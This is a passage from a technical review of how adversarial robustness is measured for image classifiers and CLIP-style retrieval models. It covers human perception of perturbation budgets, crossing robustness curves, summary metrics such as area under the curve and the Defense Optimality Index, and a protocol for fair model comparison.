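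The evidence that LPIPS matches human judgement is mixed. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often viewers noticed a perturbation, but it used averages for whole attacks, which show little about single images. An earlier behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that pixel norms, SSIM and distances inside a deep network all failed to fit human perception. LPIPS is also a neural network itself, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that imperceptible perturbations can reverse its similarity rankings.

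### What people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues showed people a photo for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another image for one second, and asked whether the two images were the same. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different, compared with 7% of pairs with a perturbation of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. A perturbation of 2/255 is therefore nearly invisible even in direct comparison, but people often notice one of 8/255. The perturbations came from attacks on classifiers trained to resist such attacks, so they may have been easier to see than perturbations made against an ordinary model.

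Perturbations are harder to spot without the original image for comparison. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which people labeled 50 images, half of them attacked, as clean or perturbed. They identified 27.4% of the attacked images at a budget of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They also mislabeled more of the clean images at 8/255 than at 16/255, so some of the 27.4% were correct guesses.

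In a second test, people saw 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These rates show that attacks with the same budget can look very different. They don't measure how often people would detect each attack, because every image was attacked and people had to pick half, which fixes the average at 50%.

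Researchers disagree about which budgets are small. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used an image at 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed picture. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six US election security experts looked at physical examples and chose 16/255 as imperceptible.

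### When the old label stops fitting

The best evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a picture shows comes from classification. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust classifier at 8/255 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide. The attack fooled the model on 2,629 images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

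By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Removing the 727 images raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact count is uncertain because only three people, all from the team, judged the images. Even so, counting all 2,629 failures as model errors is clearly too harsh.

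*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives similar examples at 8/255. One attack turned a house into a road for both the model and human viewers, and another turned the sea into a mountain.

Both cases involve models that are hard to fool. This is probably because such models ignore fine noise, so an attacker mostly has to change shapes that people also use. Undefended CLIP fails at much smaller perturbations. The CIFAR-10 count can't be applied to Flickr30k, where the photographs are much larger and the captions describe several things at once. For example, a perturbation might erase a dog's red collar and make one of the photograph's five captions wrong while the other four still fit.

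### Does the attacker's target appear in the picture?

Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested how much of an attacker's chosen target other models can find in an attacked image. They attacked six image encoders: ordinary CLIP, SigLIP, and four versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES). Each attack moved a photo toward the text for a randomly chosen class and away from the text for its true class, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, 16/255 or 64/255. For each encoder and budget, they used 300 image-target pairs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

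The attacked model's own similarity score can't settle the question, because the attack is designed to raise it. Yang and Zhou therefore used outside judges. The main one was a ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images, which played no part in the attacks. Let $z_c$ be its raw score for class $c$. For a target class $a$, they computed its lead over the other classes,

$$m_a=z_a-\log\operatorname*{mean}_{c\ne a}e^{z_c}$$

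and measured how much this lead grew from the clean image to the attacked one. An attack might raise many wrong classes at once just by damaging the picture. To correct for that, they subtracted the average growth for 16 other classes chosen at random. With $\Delta$ for the change from clean to attacked, the evidence for the target is

$$S_a=\Delta m_a-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{a'}\Delta m_{a'}$$

They also needed to know what counts as a high value, so they blended photos with real pictures of the target class at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The evidence rose with every step. Before running the main tests, they set the reference level at 5.37, the value for a 50% blend. A separate check confirmed that the judge could recognise clean pictures of the target classes.

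The table gives the mean evidence from the run with all six encoders. The last column is the share of images whose target was among the judge's five most likely classes.

| Attacked encoder | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | Target in top five, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
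| PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

The evidence that the picture itself has changed grows with the perturbation budget for every encoder. At 4/255 it is tiny for all six. At 16/255 it is larger for the robust encoders than for the others, and for CLIP and SigLIP it stays close to zero even at 64/255. A second judge, a Vision Transformer, produced the same ranking of encoders at 16/255 and 64/255.

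No result reached the reference level of 5.37, measured on the 50% blend. The closest was 5.24, for TeCoA at 64/255 in an earlier run with three encoders. When Yang and Zhou measured the 50% blend again on other images, they got 4.65. They call the three results between 4.65 and 5.37 undecided (TeCoA at 64/255 in both runs and PMG at 64/255).

CLIP's own scores would have given the opposite impression. After the attack at 64/255, the image's similarity to the target text was 0.49 under CLIP, the highest of the six, compared with 0.32 under TeCoA. Running PGD for 100 steps raised CLIP's score to 0.63, but the judge found no additional evidence. Within each robust encoder, images that gained more similarity also tended to gain more evidence, but CLIP showed no such link.

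The main attack may not have used all of its largest budget. It took 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, which can move a pixel value by at most about 0.2 (51/255) if values run from 0 to 1. This probably matters little, because the 100-step attacks didn't reach the reference level either.

It is more uncertain what the judge responds to. The judge is a neural network, so a perturbation might fool it without drawing anything that people would recognise. Perturbations made on robust models transfer well, as Mei and colleagues found when they used FARE as a source in retrieval. Subtracting random classes doesn't remove this effect, because a successful targeted transfer also raises one particular class. Yang and Zhou had no human viewers, so they can't tell whether the picture changed or the judge was fooled. Bartoldson and colleagues' images did fool people, which suggests that at least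 some of the change is real.

The study also didn't test retrieval, and it measured only whether the target had appeared, not whether the original subject had disappeared. A 50% blend of a dog and a bicycle still contains the dog, and a caption about the dog may still be the best match, so the reference level doesn't mark the budget at which a caption stops being correct. The results do support the claim that CLIP's collapse at 4/255 has little to do with new content in the picture.

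### Should 8/255 be the limit?

A fixed limit on perturbation size is practical because it gives every paper the same test and prevents an attack from succeeding by replacing the picture. Undefended retrieval models also have little recall left to measure above 8/255.

The 8/255 limit isn't a natural boundary. Viewers noticed 39% of perturbations of that size in direct comparison, and hundreds of CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their labels. The limit can also be too strict, because many attackers don't need to hide. A seller who wants a product photo to rank higher may not care if it looks grainy. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) argue this for classifiers and train models to resist visible perturbations of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that perturbations this large change the class people see in some images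 but not in others. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that leave the label unchanged.

Large budgets are also useful for testing the attack, since an attack that still fails when it can replace the whole picture is broken. This test is valid even if the captions no longer describe the perturbed picture.

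It is sensible to measure recall across the whole range of budgets but to limit the conclusions drawn from it. Up to 4/255, a tester can treat lost recall as model error. At 8/255, this is still reasonable for undefended models, but people need to check the results for robust ones. From 16/255 upward, recall is best reported as a diagnostic unless people have confirmed that the captions still fit the images.

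A tester can check with little work whether a perturbation has changed what a picture shows. The tester draws a random sample of the failed queries and shows people each attacked picture with its original captions and the wrong caption that the model ranked first. If an original caption still fits better, the failure is the model's; otherwise, the query has lost its match. If 80 of 1,000 queries have lost their match and 300 of the rest succeed, removing those 80 raises recall from 30% to 32.6% (300/920). To compare models, the tester should remove the same queries for all of them, because otherwise a model benefits whenever an attack ruins its pictures. If people find no lost match in a sample of 100 failures, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3% of all the failures have lost their match.

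## How can models be ranked when their curves cross?

If one model's recall curve lies above another's at every budget, that model is more robust. If the curves cross, each model is better over part of the range, and a ranking holds only for the budgets used to produce it. Crossings are common among image classifiers and also occur in some retrieval results. A summary number such as the area under the curve still gives a ranking, but that ranking depends on how the budgets are weighted. Some summary numbers also give a model a better score because its recall is low before any perturbation.

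### Reversals among classifiers

Risse and colleagues compared five small convolutional networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of test images each network gets wrong under PGD. KW trains against a provable bound on the worst case, and the two MMR methods push the boundaries between classes away from the training images.

| Training | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
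|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |
| Standard training | 60% | 99% | 100% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 but the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255. The last-place result comes from a single data point, but the error there is 19 points higher than KW's. If errors grow linearly between the tested budgets, the two methods' curves cross at about 2/255, the budget that many retrieval papers use.

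Testing a few more budgets doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold at untested ones. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there can be two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Real curves are less erratic, but they can also cross. In 2019, before this proof, Dong and colleagues found that one defence beat adversarial training under white-box attacks at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but lost to it at 0.15 (about 38/255).

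In the largest recent comparison, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten robust ImageNet classifiers at ten l-infinity budgets. The benchmark they started from ranks models only at 4/255. Every model moved by at least two places across the ten budgets. They identify only one l-infinity pair that swaps places above 4/255, so if that count is complete, most of the reordering happens below it.

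### Reversals in retrieval

In retrieval, the curves of defended and undefended models cross most clearly. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the original CLIP has higher clean R@1 than most of its robust versions, but its R@1 is almost zero at 2/255. The curves of robust models also cross each other. The next table compares FARE with PMG-AFT and, separately, QT-AFT with AGFT. PMG-AFT trains on attacked images while keeping predictions close to the original CLIP's. Each cell gives recall in percent before and after PGD at 2/255.

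| Model and test | K | Better without an attack | Its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k, image-to-text | 1 | FARE: 78.70 → 52.50 | PMG-AFT: 76.00 → 54.70 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k, image-to-text | 10 | FARE: 96.90 → 84.80 | PMG-AFT: 95.50 → 83.20 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k, text-to-image | 1 | FARE: 61.62 → 39.34 | PMG-AFT: 59.44 → 42.20 |
| SigLIP, COCO, image-to-text | 1 | QT-AFT: 56.86 → 32.38 | AGFT: 54.56 → 34.96 |
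| SigLIP, COCO, image-to-text | 10 | QT-AFT: 87.18 → 65.68 | AGFT: 85.90 → 67.32 |

In the first row, PMG-AFT's lead under attack is 22 queries out of 1,000. Chance could explain this lead if the two models disagree on more than about 125 queries, which is likely. The lead is more credible because the same reversal appears over 5,000 captions in the text-to-image row. The SigLIP reversal has the strongest support, because it comes from 5,000 separate images and the leads are 115 and 129 queries.

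Whether two curves cross also depends on K. At R@10, FARE beats PMG-AFT in image-to-text retrieval both with and without the attack, so their curves no longer cross, while the AGFT and QT-AFT curves still do. With only two budgets, these tests can show that two curves cross, but not where they cross or whether they cross again at 4/255.

### Can a weak attack create a crossing?

Measured curves are upper bounds, so an apparent crossing may only mean that the attack works better on one model than on the other. Nie and colleagues report such a case in classification. R-Adapt+ starts 10.8 points above FARE on clean images but falls 0.2 points below it under PGD at 4/255, with 53.5% against 53.7%. Under APGD at the same budget, R-Adapt+ leads by 57.2% to 52.8%. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the fair comparison takes the lower figure for each model. That gives 53.5% and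 52.8%, and the curves no longer cross. (Both figures may still be much too high, since the attacks seem poorly matched to the defended models.)

Giving every model the same number of attack steps doesn't make the test equally hard for all of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 image encoders as classifiers, mostly limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length rather than its largest single change. One Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct answers under ten-step PGD but only 8.4% under 200 steps at the same perturbation limit. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only two points. Across all 42 encoders, the ten-step result did not predict which ones would collapse (rank correlation −0.006).

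A quantity they call drift predicted it much better:

$$\rho=\frac{D_{\text{PGD}}-D_{\text{FGSM}}}{L}$$

Ten-step PGD lowers the margin by $D_{\text{PGD}}$, and a single FGSM step lowers it by $D_{\text{FGSM}}$. $L$ is the drop predicted by the gradient at the clean image. For the l-infinity norm, $L$ is $\epsilon\|\nabla m\|_1$, the same estimate that gives a query's approximate critical budget. High drift means that PGD gained a lot by changing direction after the first step, so more steps will probably lower the margin further.

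Drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss, and 0.819 in a separate l-infinity test. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points when the attack went from ten steps to 200. If there had been only enough compute to retest the 11 encoders with the highest drift, all 11 would have been among these 17. Retesting the 11 with the highest ten-step survival would have caught only five. The study doesn't test whether drift works as well for retrieval margins.

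### What each summary number rewards

Write $c$ for clean recall and $R(\epsilon)$ for recall under attack.

| Number | Definition | Rewards | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at one budget | $R(\epsilon)$ | Correct results at that budget | All other budgets |
| Absolute drop | $c-R(\epsilon)$ | Losing few points, even from a low start | How many queries succeed |
| Relative drop | $(c-R(\epsilon))/c$ | Keeping a large share of clean recall | How high clean recall was |
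| Conditional ASR | Share of initially correct queries that fail | The same as relative drop, if the attack rescues no queries | How high clean recall was |
| All-query ASR | $1-R(\epsilon)$ | The same as recall at one budget | How many failures the attack caused |
| Halving budget | Budget at which $R(\epsilon)=c/2$ | A slow early decline | Clean recall and the tail of the curve |
| Area under the curve | $\int R(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$ | High recall over the whole range | Where in the range recall is high |
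| Defense Optimality Index | Area divided by that of an ideal model | The same as area | The absolute level of recall |

The absolute and relative drops are both popular. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (Schiappa et al., 2023) subtracts each drop from 1 to get a score, with the absolute drop written as a fraction, so the relative score is $R/c$. The paper uses the relative score for text-to-video retrieval with ordinary corruptions such as blur and compression, where it can exceed 1 because some corruptions improve recall.

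Ranking models by how much recall they lose under attack can favour a model with lower recall at every tested budget. In Cui and colleagues' image-to-text test on Flickr30k, TRAG has higher R@1 than AGFT both before the attack (81.1% against 77.2%) and after it (58.7% against 56.8%). But AGFT loses 20.4 percentage points while TRAG loses 22.4, and AGFT also keeps a larger share of its clean recall, so it would rank above TRAG by either absolute or relative drop.

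Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, give a more extreme case from question answering. At 16/255, Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA (6.6 points against 10.6) but ended much lower, at 36.2% against 76.8%. Llama had started at only 42.8%, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Meta reports 75.2% for the same model, and the difference is probably due to how the test was set up.

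The halving budget is the median critical budget of the queries that succeed without an attack. A model that fails on hard, fragile queries even without an attack can therefore have a higher halving budget, because the median excludes those queries.

The area under the accuracy curve avoids this problem because a query that fails without any perturbation adds nothing to it. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) divides the area by the largest budget tested, which gives the average accuracy over the range and is easier to read.

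The Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which Scionis and colleagues introduced for classifiers, compares each model with an imaginary one that combines the strengths of all the models in the comparison. Let $d(x;f)$ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation found for input $x$ on model $f$. The imaginary model is as hard to fool on each input as the best real one:

$$d^*(x)=\max_f d(x;f),\qquad \mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{A(f)}{A^*}$$

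Here $A(f)$ is the area under the model's curve and $A^*$ is the area under the curve produced by the distances $d^*$. Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the imaginary model fails on every input. A DOI of 1 means no other model did better on any input.

Ranking models by DOI can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy at one budget. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with the highest l-infinity DOI, 87.7%, comes third at the usual budget of 8/255. Its accuracy there is 66.5%, while the two leaders both have 67.8% and DOIs of 83.8% and 83.7%. Its curve is lower than theirs at 8/255 but encloses more area, so it must be higher at some other budget, which means the curves cross. Two of the ImageNet models have similar accuracy at 4/255, 45.2% and 46.0%, but the less accurate one has a DOI of 74.1% and the other 65.9%.

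### A worked example

Two invented retrieval models, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 image queries. Model A has higher clean recall, but its recall falls faster than B's as the perturbation budget grows. The last column gives the share of queries on which at least one model succeeds, which is needed to calculate the DOI.

| Budget | Recall of A | Recall of B | Either model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
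| 0 | 80% | 62% | 84% |
| 1/255 | 68% | 56% | 74% |
| 2/255 | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 16% | 28% | 34% |
| 8/255 | 2% | 10% | 11% |

Joining the points with straight lines and stopping all areas at the stated budget gives these results:

| Summary number | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 2/255 | 50% | 46% | A |
| All-query ASR at 2/255 | 50% | 54% | A |
| Absolute drop at 2/255 | 30 points | 16 points | B |
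| Relative drop at 2/255 | 37.5% | 25.8% | B |
| Recall at 4/255 | 16% | 28% | B |
| Halving budget | 2.6/255 | 3.7/255 | B |
| Average recall from 0 to 4/255 (area) | 49.8% | 46.0% | A |
| Average recall from 0 to 8/255 (area) | 29.4% | 32.5% | B |
| DOI from 0 to 8/255 | 71% | 79% | B |

B wins six of the nine rows, but counting wins isn't a meaningful way to rank the models because several rows measure nearly the same thing. At 2/255, A has higher recall, while B has smaller values on both drop measures, for the same attack and queries. A is the better model at that budget because it returns more correct results. B's drops are smaller only because its recall was lower before the attack.

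The two models are most usefully ranked by budget, with A better up to about 2.5/255 and B better beyond that. The crossing point is uncertain. At 2/255, A alone succeeds on 14% of the queries and B alone on 10%, so A leads by four points, with a margin of error of about three points.

### Is a single number still worth having?

When models are ranked by the area under their curves, the winner can depend on the range of perturbation budgets, as it does in the example. Testers should therefore choose the range before seeing any results, based on what an attacker could plausibly do and how large the perturbations can get before the captions no longer match the images. If a slightly different range would change the winner, the report should give both the areas and the point where the curves cross.

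The spacing of the budgets can also affect the ranking. Averaging the five recall figures in the example gives 43.2% for A and 40.4% for B, although B has the larger area over the same range. A has the higher average because three of the five tested budgets are at or below 2/255, an uneven spacing that the area corrects for.

A model's DOI depends on which other models are in the comparison, because a strong new model raises $A^*$ and lowers the other models' scores. The order of the existing models can't change, because their scores all share the same denominator. The range extends until every model has failed on every input, so $A(f)$ is just the model's average critical budget, regardless of the other models. Within one comparison, the DOI therefore ranks models exactly as the full area does. It also indicates how much room for improvement the best models have left. Scores from two different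 pools of models aren't comparable, which is why Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool.

Using the full range of budgets is also a drawback for retrieval, because it gives weight to budgets at which a caption may no longer describe the picture. Computing both areas only up to a fixed budget, as in the example, avoids this problem, and the ranking still does not depend on the pool.

A company that runs a search engine may care about one budget only. Then recall at that budget is the right number, and the area is a distraction. But few companies know their attackers that well, and most of their queries won't be attacked at all. It is more useful to ask how common attacks would have to be before the more robust model pays off. Suppose one model leads by $g_0$ points on clean images and the other by $g_\epsilon$ points under attack. The second returns more correct results overall once the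 share of attacked queries exceeds

$$p=\frac{g_0}{g_0+g_\epsilon}$$

In the invented example, B is the better choice only if attacks at 4/255 make up more than 60% of all queries (18/30). With Cui and colleagues' figures for Flickr30k image queries at 2/255, TeCoA is a better choice than the original CLIP when attacks exceed 23% of queries, and TRAG is better than the original CLIP when they exceed 2.5%. The calculation assumes white-box attackers and weights all failures equally. If the attacked queries matter most, the threshold is lower.

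### A protocol for fair comparison

Results from different papers rarely meet the conditions for a ranking. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives FARE's classification accuracy as 70.6% on clean images, 44.6% at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255, a budget it wasn't trained for. Nie and colleagues, who trained FARE at 4/255, report 52.8% there. Setting R-Adapt+'s 57.2% against the 18.6% would turn a lead of about four points into one of almost 39. A comparison of retrieval models should instead rerun all of them under one set of rules:

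1. **Gallery.** Use the same queries and the same full gallery for every model, and the same rule for ties. In text-to-image retrieval, state whether the attack changes every gallery image or only the correct one.
2. **Image resolution.** Start from the same stored photos and apply the budget to them before resizing, with each model's own resizing inside the gradient, because input sizes differ between models. Round the attacked images to whole levels before ranking.
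3. **Attack effort.** Attack each model with its own gradients and with the same set of attacks, and keep the best result. Double the steps until recall settles for every model, even if one of them needs far more steps than another. If compute is short, spend it first on the models with the highest drift.
4. **Budgets.** Test at 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and add points wherever two curves come close. Give the budget that each robust model was trained on, since its curve may drop steeply just beyond it.
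5. **Metric.** Print recall itself, including clean recall, in both directions. Li and colleagues warn that a failure at R@1 may only mean that the right item has slipped to second or third place, so R@5 and R@10 should be there as well. Choose any summary number, and its range, before running the attacks.
6. **Uncertainty.** Draw 1,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep each image's captions with it. Recompute the difference between the two models at every budget, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the margin, and the same draws show how far the crossing point moves.
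7. **Repeated attacks.** Run the attack several times with different random starts and report the spread. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, do this for image descriptions, with four runs per budget. Two of their models swap places between budgets of 0.05 and 0.10, but the success rates are all between 99.6% and 99.8%, with standard deviations of nearly 0.1 points, so the swap means little.
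8. **Data.** Publish the smallest successful budget for each image query and model, and the ranks under each attacked gallery for text-to-image retrieval. Readers can then compute whichever summary number suits their own use.
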